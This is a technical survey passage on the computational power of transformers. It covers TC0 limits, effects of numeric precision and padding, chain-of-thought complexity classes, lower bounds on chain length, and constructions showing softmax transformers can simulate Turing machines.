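A transformer with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth $3 + (9 + 2D)L$, where the 3 is for the table that encodes the input tokens and their positions. The depth does not depend on $n$.

Only the additions need majority gates. Majority gates can be used to build threshold gates, which output 1 if at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. To count the 1s among $n$ bits, a circuit uses $n$ threshold gates in parallel, for "at least 1", "at least 2" and so on. If the gate for "at least 7" is on and the gate for "at least 8" is off, the count is 7. A fixed number of further layers can then use such counts to add $n$ numbers. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size that have only AND, OR and NOT gates cannot even compute whether most of their inputs are 1.

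TC0 is an upper limit, and an ordinary transformer probably falls short of it. One pass compares about $n^2$ pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, closed this gap by appending blank tokens to the input. The blanks contain no information, but the transformer can use their positions as workspace. If there are $n^k$ blanks, each can stand for one choice of $k$ input positions, and the transformer can check a condition on all these choices at once. With polynomially many blanks, transformers with hard attention and logarithmic precision recognise exactly the languages in TC0. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, extended this to softmax attention, provided that a simple procedure constructs the model for each input length.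 They also found that if the numbers keep a constant number of bits and the vectors get longer instead, the transformers recognise exactly the languages in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates.

### Why more precision does not help

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that a softmax transformer stays in TC0 even if the number of bits per number grows polynomially with the input length. Unbounded precision, by contrast, makes a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons Turing-complete.

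A lookup table for $n$-bit numbers would have $2^n$ rows, so Chiang instead uses the fact that TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers with polynomially many bits. The circuit computes the exponentials in softmax by adding enough terms of a Taylor series to get every required bit. Adding floating-point numbers is harder because they may differ greatly in size. The circuit sorts them into blocks of similar size. The block with the largest numbers determines the rounded sum, and the next block matters only when the first block's sum lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers.

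Chiang also shows that hard attention stays in TC0 without rounding if the weights are rational and the network has no layer normalisation. A sum of $n$ fractions can need about $n$ times as many bits as each fraction, so the numbers can get longer by a factor of about $n$ in every layer. With 1,000 tokens and three layers, they can become about a billion times longer, but their length is still polynomial in $n$ because the number of layers is fixed. For softmax without rounding, he proves the same limit as long as the scores for accepted and rejected strings stay at least $2^{-p(n)}$ apart for some polynomial $p$.

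A nonlinear recurrent network with polynomial precision can solve some of the hardest problems in P because it performs an update for every symbol. A transformer can store just as much in its numbers, but its fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations on them. More precision alone therefore can't make a single pass Turing-complete. This conclusion doesn't depend on any conjecture, because an ordinary computer can solve every problem in uniform TC0 in polynomial time, and some computable problems provably take longer.

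At a given input size, extra bits of precision can still let a transformer compute more functions. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) constructs functions that one softmax layer can compute at a certain precision but not with fewer bits.

### What lies outside TC0

The formula $(0 \land \neg 1) \lor (\neg 0 \land 1)$ is true because the first bracket has the value 0 and the second has the value 1. Chiang points out that transformers can check whether such a formula is well formed by matching brackets. Evaluating such formulas is one of the hardest problems in NC1, as is tracking swapped balls. If TC0 and NC1 are different, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer can evaluate formulas of every length in a single pass.

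Merrill and Sabharwal list harder problems, for which the limits depend on safer assumptions. A transformer cannot decide in a single pass whether a given context-free grammar (a set of rewriting rules) generates a given string, unless TC0 equals P, or whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, unless TC0 equals NP. All these limits concern sufficiently long inputs, and a transformer may well solve short cases.

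A transformer cannot compute the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s in a single pass, and the proof relies on no unproven assumptions. The permanent is the number of ways to pick a 1 from each row so that no two are in the same column. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 marks a job that a worker can do, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. For three workers who can each do any of three jobs, the permanent is 6.

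The proof depends on how simple the circuits are to describe. The earliest of these bounds put looser conditions on the circuits, and later papers tightened them, according to Strobl and colleagues. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed that an algorithm can answer any question about a single gate or wire of these circuits in time proportional to $\log n$. Eric Allender had proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits meeting this condition cannot compute the permanent. Chiang's circuits also meet it, so transformers with polynomial precision can't compute the permanent either.

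The same paper also shows that every transformer with logarithmic precision is equivalent to a logical formula that may use "for all positions", "for some position" and "for at least half of the positions". For $a^nb^n$, such a formula requires that at least half of the symbols are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a.

### One pass at fixed precision

If a position attends equally to $n$ others, each gets the weight $1/n$, which rounds to 0 at fixed precision once $n$ is large enough. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, this happens beyond about 67 million tokens in float16, $2^{134}$ in bfloat16, and only 2,048 in an 8-bit format. Attention can therefore give nonzero weight to only a bounded number of positions at once.

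What a transformer can compute in a single pass depends on its kind of attention. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, studied transformers without positional encodings in which each position attends to only one earlier position, the latest of those with the highest score. These transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, as Mamba does at fixed precision. They can recognise strings of the form abab…ab, but not strings of a's of even length. With sinusoidal positional encodings, they can also recognise even length, because an encoding can alternate between two values. They still can't check whether a string of a's and b's has an even number of b's, which a recurrent network can do with a few one-bit neurons.

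Softmax is weaker still at fixed precision. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that softmax transformers without positional encoding, in which each position attends only to earlier ones, recognise exactly the languages of automata that never return to a state they have left. These transformers can recognise strings that begin with b, because the automaton decides at the first symbol and keeps that decision, but not strings that end in b, because the automaton has to go back and forth between two states.

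In logical terms, these transformers can test only whether some property held at an earlier position, and they can nest such tests to a fixed depth. Testing whether there is a b with an a somewhere before it takes depth two. Li and Cotterell show that tests nested at most $K$ deep cannot distinguish $K$ copies of ab from the same string with one more a at the end, although the two strings end in different symbols. Attention that picks the latest position can tell them apart by reading the last symbol.

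When attention weights can round to zero, a transformer may fail to detect that an a occurred earlier. Suppose precision is so low that attention detects an earlier a only if there is exactly one. On the string ababa, it works at positions 2 and 3 but fails at positions 4 and 5, where there are two earlier a's. The transformer can mark each a where this attention succeeded, here only the one at position 3. The next layer then looks for an earlier marked a and succeeds at positions 4 and 5. Together, the two layers give the right answer at every position. The same method works for any fixed limit on the number of earlier a's that attention can handle, because it marks only a bounded number of positions.

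Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the best accuracy over 15 runs for each language.

| Language | In the class? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| contains an a | yes | 100% |
| begins with b | yes | 100% |
| contains an a and, anywhere later, a b | yes | 100% |
| contains ab (with a third letter in the alphabet) | no | 62.1% |
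| ends in b | no | 64.8% |
| ab repeated any number of times | no | 87.7% |
| has an even number of b's | no | 52.1% |
| $a^nb^n$ | no | 83.3% |

The best LSTM run scored 100% on every language. The transformer's results match the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain its failures. The networks used 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough to spread attention over 500 positions and count them, as Li and Cotterell note. The theoretical limit applies only to much longer strings, so the experiment shows what the networks learned at these lengths.

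Language models use positional encodings, which enlarge the class of languages a transformer can recognise. According to Li and Cotterell, an encoding adds exactly the ability to test properties of positions. For example, with an encoding that alternates between two values, a transformer can recognise abab…ab by checking that every a is at an odd position, every b is at an even one, and the length is even.

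### Layers that grow with the logarithm of the input

All these limits assume a fixed number of layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers can recognise every regular language if they repeat a block of layers, with the same weights each time, about $\log_2 n$ times on an input of length $n$. Each input symbol acts on an automaton as a function from states to states. In the automaton that checks whether the number of 1s is even, a 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves them alone. The transformer combines these functions in neighbouring pairs, then in pairs of pairs, as can be done with the matrices of a linear recurrent layer. The string 1011 gives the functions swap, stay, swap, swap. The first round of combining reduces them to swap, stay, and the second to a single swap, so the number of 1s is odd.

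If each layer may have its own weights, the construction needs $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers can therefore recognise any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can do so on up to 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, but these figures don't round the number of rounds up to a whole number.)

A repeated block can also decide whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. Once the transformer has computed which nodes are connected by paths of at most 4 steps, it can find those connected by paths of at most 8 steps by looking for a midpoint. This construction needs 32 layers for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the larger size practically unbounded, but the number of blank tokens limits the graph size long before the number of layers does. The construction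 uses one blank token for every combination of start, midpoint and end, which is about 2 million for 128 nodes and $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion.

Other ways of adding computation help less than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 if its vectors grow polynomially with input length, or if it writes only about $\log n$ intermediate tokens. They also trained transformers to compose sequences of up to 1,024 even permutations of five objects, and measured the length at which accuracy fell below 95%. Doubling that length took about five more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model increased it by only about seven permutations.

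With polynomially many blanks and on the order of $(\log n)^d$ rounds, transformers recognise exactly TC$^d$, the problems solvable by threshold circuits whose depth grows at the same rate. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as adding workspace and looping as adding sequential depth. Over all $d$, these classes together make up NC, the problems that parallel computers solve very quickly. Unless NC equals P, these transformers cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits or check strings against arbitrary context-free grammars.

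### The argument from operations per token

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues for a much broader limit, that a language model, or an agent built on one, cannot correctly carry out a task that takes more than $N^2 d$ operations, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $d$ is the length of the model's vectors. A transformer performs about $N^2 d$ operations on such a prompt, regardless of what the prompt contains. In the paper's tests, a three-billion-parameter Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt. The argument relies on the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, which shows that a machine can solve more problems when given more time.

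If a model must answer yes or no in a single token, the length of the prompt fixes how many operations it can perform. Some problems provably take far more, so the model must get some of their inputs wrong. For one pass, though, the TC0 bound is usually stricter. An ordinary computer can evaluate a Boolean formula in time proportional to its length, far less than the roughly $N^2 d$ operations in a pass, yet a single pass probably can't evaluate long formulas.

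Sikka and Sikka confuse the size of a problem with the length of the prompt, so several of their examples don't support their conclusion. They note that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, so its length $N$ is at least $2n^2$, and $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$. Two 100 × 100 matrices take a million multiplications, while $N^2$ is at least 400 million.

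Another of their examples is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. Brute force would compare about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes, but a standard dynamic-programming method needs only about 420 million steps, far fewer than the Llama model used for its 17 tokens. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities in every known method, so their conclusion is very likely right when there are many cities and the answer is one token.

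The argument fails when the model may write many tokens, because each token requires another pass. If a model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 more, recomputing everything each time, it performs about 2,300 times as many operations as in one pass over the prompt. If the model may write any number of tokens, the number of operations is unbounded.

Sikka and Sikka's example of listing all strings of length $k$ over a set of tokens compares the computation needed for the whole list with the computation available in one pass. But a model that lists all 1,048,576 strings of length 20 over two tokens runs at least one pass per string. They also say a model cannot work out how many strings there are, but in this case that only requires calculating $2^{20}$.

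One argument that reasoning models share the limits of a single pass, despite writing long intermediate texts, is that their basic operation still has the same complexity. But each step of a Turing machine is only a table lookup, and a long enough series of them can compute anything computable. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly uses written steps to simulate Turing machines with softmax attention and rounded numbers.

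Their other reply, that models have too small a token budget for many tasks, is stronger. A fixed cap on tokens again limits the total number of operations, so the time hierarchy theorem applies. They cite Apple researchers' tests on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving 10 discs takes 1,023 moves and moving 20 takes 1,048,575. A model that can write only 100,000 tokens can't list the moves for 20 discs, however good its reasoning. The same is true of any program that can print only 100,000 symbols, and a higher cap would let the same network write out longer solutions.

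For many tasks, checking an answer takes much less time than finding it, although Sikka and Sikka also claim that one agent generally cannot check another's work because checking takes as long as solving. To check whether AB = C for 100 × 100 matrices, one can compare A(Br) with Cr, where r is a random column of 0s and 1s. This takes about 30,000 multiplications, instead of the million needed to multiply A by B directly. It catches a wrong product at least half the time, so twenty repetitions miss an error less than once in a million.

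## How much more can a transformer compute if it may write intermediate steps?

Each token a transformer writes before its answer gives it another pass through its layers, with access to everything written so far. The number of these tokens therefore limits its computation time, as a limit on steps does for a Turing machine.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of intermediate tokens a transformer may write affects which problems it can solve. It defines CoT($t$) as the class of problems that some transformer with logarithmic precision solves by writing $t(n)$ intermediate tokens on inputs of length $n$. If the tokens are blank, even polynomially many leave the transformer in TC0, because it can process them all at once. Each written token depends on the ones before it, so the forward passes have to happen one after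 another.

### A decoder that writes one token per machine step

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that $t$ tokens are enough to simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine. Each token records the new state, the symbols written and the head moves, much like the history in the proof by Pérez and colleagues. That proof used a separate encoder and included the number $i$ in the encoding of each position $i$. Language models have no separate encoder, and they apply layer normalisation, which shifts each vector to an average of zero and rescales it to a fixed length, so no entry can keep growing with $i$.

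The new proof uses layer normalisation to solve another problem. Attention computes averages, so at position $i$ the network knows the head's cell $h$ only as $h/i$, together with $1/i$. At position $j$ the same cell appears as $h/j$. To find earlier visits to a cell, the network must match fractions with different denominators. It does this by normalising the vector $(h/i,\ 1/i,\ -h/i,\ -1/i)$. If the head is on cell 2 at positions 4 and 6, the vectors are

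$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac14\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac16, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac16\right),$$

and both become (0.632, 0.316, −0.632, −0.316). Multiplying two such vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives exactly 1 if they stand for the same cell and less than 1 otherwise. For cells 2 and 3 it gives 0.990. Hard attention therefore finds the earlier visits, and a small extra term selects the latest one.

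The scores of neighbouring cells soon become almost equal. For cells 100 and 101 the result differs from 1 by only about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculated when rounding first makes the network read the wrong cell:

| Number format | First confusion |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 | cell 7 with cell 6 |
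| 16-bit | cell 8 with cell 7 |
| 32-bit | cell 61 with cell 60 |
| 64-bit | cell 7,875 with cell 7,874 |

In bfloat16, the first entries of the vectors for cells 6 and 7 both round to 0.699. Only the second entries still differ, and cell 6 wins because its second entry is larger (0.116 against 0.100).

The simulation also assumes that each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself, and that a layer can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. The limits Merrill and Sabharwal prove on what a chain can achieve hold with or without these changes to the standard design.

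### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

Together, the simulation and the limits give

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{SPACE}(t + \log n) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The upper bounds come from running the transformer on a Turing machine. To save space, the machine stores only the written tokens and recomputes a whole pass for each new one. A pass needs about $\log n$ cells of scratch space, which the machine can erase and reuse. To save time, it stores the vectors that attention uses, so each of the $n + t$ passes involves at most $n + t$ comparisons. With 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 written ones, that is at most 4 million comparisons per attention head.

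| Tokens written | Enough for | Never more than |
|---|---|---|
| about $\log n$ | no known gain over a single pass | L |
| about $n$ | every problem in TIME($n$), including all regular languages | SPACE($n$), and time of about $n^2$ |
| about $n^2$ | finding paths in directed graphs | time of about $n^4$ |
| any polynomial in $n$ | everything in P | P |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of intermediate steps helps. Their later paper on depth explains why by showing that a transformer with that many steps stays in TC0.

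A linear chain lets a transformer simulate a finite automaton by writing the automaton's state after each symbol. To check whether 1011 has an even number of 1s, for example, it writes "odd, odd, even, odd". It can track five swapped balls in the same way, by writing their arrangement after every swap. A single pass probably cannot track the balls through arbitrarily long lists of swaps. But linear chains cannot recognise every context-free language unless some algorithm can do so in roughly quadratic time. The fastest known algorithm takes as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which is slower than quadratic with known methods.

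With polynomially many intermediate tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the number of tokens, they can compute every computable function, provided that the number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, improving the lower bound TIME($t$) or the upper bound SPACE($t$) by more than a factor of $\log t$ would be a major advance in complexity theory, because it would change what is known about how much time is needed to simulate a computation that uses a given amount of space.

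### How long a chain has to be

The simulation gives an upper bound on the number of intermediate steps a transformer needs, but far fewer may be enough. For example, a Turing machine needs $n$ steps to check that a string of length $n$ contains no 0, because it has to read every symbol. A transformer can do this without writing any intermediate steps, because one attention head can search the whole string for a 0.

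Turing-machine running times therefore give only weak lower bounds on chain length. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least $n^6$ steps, the chain must have at least about $n^3$ tokens, because otherwise simulating the transformer would solve the problem faster. But Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, point out that almost no such lower bounds are known for specific problems. For example, nobody has proved that finding a path in a graph takes more than linear time, so this argument gives no useful lower bound on the chain length for that problem.

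Stronger results come from simplified models of attention. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that if every head attends to exactly one position, a transformer needs a chain of length proportional to $n$ to decide whether a string of length $n$ has an even number of 1s.

Each head reads only one symbol, but which one it reads can depend on the entire input, as in the search for a 0. The proof fixes some of the input symbols so that they draw the heads' attention away from the rest. After that, every vector in the network depends on at most $c$ of the remaining symbols, where $c$ doesn't grow with $n$. Fixing a constant number of further symbols for each written token then determines the whole chain and the answer. If that constant is 100 and the network writes 1,000 tokens for an input of a million symbols,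 fixing 100,000 more symbols determines the answer, although most of the input is still free. This is impossible for parity, because changing a single free symbol changes the answer.

The theorem holds even if there is a separate network for every input length and the vocabulary of the chain grows. It also covers majority, whether a string has more 1s than 0s, since fixing a tenth of the bits cannot determine the answer. Amiri and colleagues show that a regular language needs no chain if it is in AC0 and a linear-length chain if it is not. Multiplying numbers, finding a median and finding a path in a graph all need chains at least linear in the size of the problem, and these bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors.

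Tomlinson and colleagues instead limit how much information can flow into one new token. Wherever the sequence is cut, the part after the cut may use all of its own tokens, but it gets only an $a$-bit summary and up to $b$ individual tokens from the part before, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Parity is easy in this model because one bit of summary is enough, but majority is not, because the summary would need about $\log n$ bits to hold a count.

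Majority provably takes a chain of length proportional to $n$, as does deciding whether two numbers in a list sum to zero with the last number in modular arithmetic. Finding a path provably takes a chain proportional to the number of edges in the graph. The length of GPT-5.2's reasoning on these three tasks also grew about linearly with the input. Following a series of pointers needs a chain only as long as the series, however long the input is.

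In this model the summary can be any function of the text, even one that no algorithm can compute. This makes the lower bounds more convincing, since they hold however a network prepares its summary, but makes upper bounds meaningless. If the device copies its input once, at least one side of every cut contains a complete copy, so it can solve any problem, including undecidable ones, with $n + 1$ tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore also study a restricted version, in which the same kind of device must be able to compute the summary. The restricted device solves majority with about $n \log n$ tokens and finds paths in a graph of $n$ nodes with about $n^2$.

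The lower bounds depend heavily on the model of attention:

| Problem | One position per head | Constant-size summaries | Softmax, logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | about $n$ tokens | none | none in principle |
| More 1s than 0s | about $n$ tokens | about $n$ tokens | none in principle |
| Path in a graph with $m$ edges | at least about $m$ tokens | at least about $m$ tokens | more than about $\log n$, unless the problem is in TC0 |

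A softmax transformer can compute majority in one layer by averaging the input bits, so these theorems do not prove that real transformers need long chains for parity or majority. They describe networks whose heads each concentrate on a few tokens, which Amiri and colleagues consider a fair approximation because interpretability studies have found many such heads in language models. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) instead bounds what a transformer can still do once someone erases the content of its chain, whatever algorithm trained it.

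### Simulating counters with softmax attention

The simulations so far use hard attention. Whether softmax attention is enough for Turing-completeness was an open question until Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved that it is, in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. Finding the tape head's position and its last visit to a cell is difficult with softmax, so their network simulates a counter machine, which has no tape. Given unlimited time, a machine with a few counters can compute anything computable.

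The network writes one token for each move of the counter machine, naming the move. A counter's value is its starting value plus the sum of all changes so far, which the network can read off by counting how often each move appears in the text. Take a machine that accepts strings with an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting 2 until the counter is at zero. On the input aabaa it works like this:

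| Position | Token there | Counter | Average that attention computes | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a | 4 | 4/5 | subtract 2 |
| 6 | subtract 2 | 2 | 2/6 | subtract 2 |
| 7 | subtract 2 | 0 | 0/7 | accept |

Attention weights all positions equally, so it averages the +1 from each a and the −2 from each "subtract 2". This average is the counter divided by the position, so it is positive, zero or negative whenever the counter is, and the counter machine uses only that information. With three a's, the counter would go from 3 to 1 to −1. No rule covers a negative counter, so the network stops without accepting.

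The average still has to be precise enough to distinguish a counter at 1 from a counter at 0. At position $i$ the two averages are $1/i$ and 0, so the number of bits must grow with the logarithm of the length. A feed-forward layer with fixed weights also responds less and less to $1/i$ as $i$ grows. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Ordinary ReLU units can imitate this jump up to any given length, but longer texts require steeper slopes.

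They also multiply all attention scores by $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the sequence. If one position scores 5 points higher than each of 999,999 others, softmax gives it a weight of only about 0.00015, because the others' small weights add up. If the gap is just 2 points before the scores are multiplied by $\log n$, its weight is 0.999999, and it stays near 1 for longer sequences. The scaling adds no trained parameters, but standard transformers don't include it.

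### Why the counters need positions

Without position information, this method works for inputs in which the order of the letters doesn't matter or is fixed in advance, such as strings of a's followed by b's. For strings over a single letter, it recognises every language that a Turing machine can recognise.

The network fails on palindromes, however long its chain of intermediate steps. It gets information about the first half of its input only through a fixed number of counts, so Weiss and colleagues' argument about real-time counter machines applies here too. The counts don't preserve the order of the symbols, and later steps can't recover it.

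Jiang and colleagues solve this with a relative positional encoding, which changes the attention score between two positions according to where they are. Their encoding uses the binary form of the current length. For example, a text of 43 tokens has length 101011 in binary. Removing everything up to and including the first 0 leaves 1011, which has 1s in its first, third and fourth places, so at position 43 the encoding marks positions 1, 3 and 4.

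Suppose the input is abaa, which has a's at positions 1, 3 and 4. The network writes filler tokens until the marked positions match the a's, which happens at length 43, and then writes a special token. It then writes more filler until the marked positions match the b's. The only b is at position 2, so the pattern is 0100, and the next suitable length is 100, or 1100100 in binary. The lengths 43 and 100 together fully determine the input, and the counter machine can start with them in its counters.

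The same encoding works for every Turing machine, so it can't contain the answers to any problem. It is unusual for a relative encoding, though, since ordinary ones depend only on the distance between two positions.

The method is far too slow to use. Encoding an input of $n$ symbols takes at least $2^{n+1}$ tokens, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ for an input of 100 symbols, before the simulation begins. The counter machine can also take exponentially more steps than the Turing machine it simulates. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and therefore in proportion to the number of Turing-machine steps. But the number of layers and the size of the vectors stay fixed, and Brösamle and Eckstein know of no other Turing-completeness proof for softmax transformers that uses one model for all lengths.

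### Storing only −1, 0 and 1

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the exponential slowdown by letting the network grow. They spread the binary digits of a position over many entries of a vector, writing 1 for a one and −1 for a zero, instead of storing the position as one number with many digits. With four digits and the lowest first, position 11 becomes (1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying this vector entry by entry with itself and adding the products gives 4. Doing the same with the vector for any other position gives at most 2, because at least one digit differs. This gap of at least 2 remains for sequences of any length, while the gap in the earlier construction shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

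A large gap makes it easy to replace hard attention with softmax. The network multiplies its queries and keys by a constant, which widens the gap between the best-scoring positions and the rest. For a context of 65,536 tokens and 128 entries per query, a constant of about 13.3 is enough to keep the combined error of the attention weights below 1/48.

A small error in each layer could still build up over a long computation. Every entry in the vectors should be −1, 0 or 1, so after each attention layer a small feed-forward network moves any value within 1/4 of one of these numbers to that number. This also removes rounding errors, such as the error from rounding an attention weight of 1/3. The method would not work with the layer-norm vectors of Merrill and Sabharwal, because these can take about as many different values as there are positions, so the feed-forward network would have to grow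 in proportion to the number of positions.

The rest of the construction does not need precise averages. Every few steps, the network writes the tape head's position in binary. To find the current position, it reads the last position it wrote and adds the moves since then, one per layer. To find the last token that wrote to a cell, it determines that token's position by binary search, one digit at a time. For both tasks, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the context length.

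Almost all of the numbers can then be very short. The number of significant digits stays constant. The exponents have to grow, but only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the context length, because a head that spreads its attention over $N$ positions must be able to represent the weight $1/N$. In bfloat16, the smallest number with full relative accuracy is $2^{-126}$, so Brösamle and Eckstein conclude that the format suffices for contexts of up to $2^{126}$ tokens, or about $8.5 \times 10^{37}$. (This is a little less than the $2^{134}$ mentioned earlier, where weights round to zero altogether.)

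The model's size becomes a limit much sooner. They calculate that, with rounding, the construction in a network the size of GPT-3, with 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, can handle contexts of 65,536 tokens, enough to simulate about 8,000 Turing-machine steps. Each doubling of the context requires five more layers, so a context of $2^{126}$ tokens would need 646 layers, as well as larger queries and keys.

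The feed-forward layers limit the size of the machine, because the network uses one neuron for every combination of a state and the symbols under the heads. A machine with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states has $49 \times 10^3 = 49{,}000$ combinations, which just fits into GPT-3's 49,152 neurons per layer. A sparse layer, which uses only some of its neurons for each token, could hold a larger transition table without more computation per token.

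These are loose estimates, and a more compact construction could do better. Most current language models also use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, rather than binary position codes. Brösamle and Eckstein show that a few extra layers can extract the binary digits from these rotations, though this requires slightly more precise numbers.

The practical drawback of the construction by Jiang and colleagues is its running time, whereas this result provides no single network that handles every input. A network built for 8,000 steps may fail on a computation of 9,000, and longer computations need deeper networks with different weights. If Turing-completeness requires one device for all input lengths, this result doesn't establish it, even though each network in the series is much closer to real networks.

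### One transformer for every program

The constructions above use a separate transformer for each Turing machine. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, build a single transformer that can compute any computable function if the right program is in its prompt. They note that earlier results already imply such a network exists, since a transformer can simulate a universal Turing machine. Their contribution is a simple and fast construction.

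A universal machine that reads a table of states is awkward to build into a transformer, because the table can have any number of states and tapes while the network has a fixed vocabulary. Qiu and colleagues instead write programs for a machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s, whose instructions move a head one cell, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. The vocabulary has 23 tokens and can't include one for every jump distance, so a jump over five instructions is written in the prompt as a jump token followed by five plus signs. A two-tape machine with 50 states besides the halting state becomes a program of $27 \times 50 + 1 = 1{,}351$ instructions.

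The input follows the program, encoded as a record of imaginary steps that write the input onto the first tape. The input 01 becomes 24 tokens, the last 13 of which send the machine back to the first instruction. The network then continues as if it had executed these steps itself, and writes a token or a short group of tokens for each instruction it runs. It uses attention and layer normalisation to find the next instruction and the current contents of a cell, much as Merrill and Sabharwal do.

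A single network can run any program with little overhead. A computation that takes $t$ steps on a Turing machine takes a number of tokens proportional to $t$ if the machine has two tapes, and to $t \log t$ if it has more. For a thousand steps, $t \log t$ is about 10,000, whereas Chung and Siegelmann's 54-neuron network needs on the order of $10^{18}$ steps.

The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the total length, but the constant factor is not small. The proof guarantees only that the gap between two different attention scores is at least on the order of $1/N^5$ in a text of $N$ tokens. For 1,000 tokens, the gap could be as little as $10^{-15}$, which takes about 50 bits to resolve, roughly twice the precision of a 32-bit floating-point number. The network also uses hard attention, and Qiu and colleagues set its weights by hand. The theorem therefore shows that prompting can in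 principle turn one network into a general-purpose computer, but not that a trained language model is such a network.

### What each simulation costs

Another construction, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), uses short numbers and softmax attention to simulate Boolean circuits, with the transformer writing the value of one gate after another. Turning a Turing machine into a circuit multiplies the number of steps by a logarithmic factor. Brösamle and Eckstein point out two weaknesses. The positional encodings store the circuit's wiring, so the number of parameters grows slightly faster than the length of the computation. The network also relies on rounding to turn softmax weights into exact 0s and 1s, so it can fail if its numbers are too precise.

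The table below, mostly based on a comparison by Brösamle and Eckstein, gives resource requirements up to constant factors. The Turing machine takes $t$ steps and uses $s$ tape cells on the given input, and $T$ and $S$ are the largest values of $t$ and $s$ that the model can handle.

| Construction | Layers | Vector size | Bits per number | Tokens written | Context | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
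| Pérez and colleagues (2021) | constant | constant | $\log T$ | $t$ | $t$ | hard |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) | constant | constant | $S$ | $t$ | $t$ | hard |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | $\log T$ | $t$ | $t$ | hard |
| Qiu and colleagues, one network for all programs | constant | constant | $\log T$ | $t \log t$ | $t \log t$ | hard |
| Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) | constant | $\log T$ | constant | $t \log t$ | $t \log t$ | softmax |
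| Jiang and colleagues | constant | constant | $T$ | exponential in $t$ | exponential in $t$ | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | $\log T$ | $\log T$ | $\log \log T$ | $t$ | $t$ | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | $\log S$ | $\log S$ | $\log \log S$ | $t$ | $s$ | softmax |

In the last row, the network regularly replaces its text with a summary of the machine's tape and state, so its size and context depend on how much memory the computation uses rather than how long it runs.

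The difference between $t$ and $T$ matters when choosing a model's size. Raising $T$ from a million to a trillion steps doubles $\log T$ from about 20 to 40, and the model still writes only as many tokens as each input needs. In the construction by Jiang and colleagues, the same change would multiply the number of bits by a million.

In every row, the number of layers, the vector size or the number of bits grows with $T$ or $S$. A construction by Li and Wang keeps all three constant, but its positional encoding depends on how much memory the computation may use.

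## Is a transformer of constant size and precision Turing-complete?

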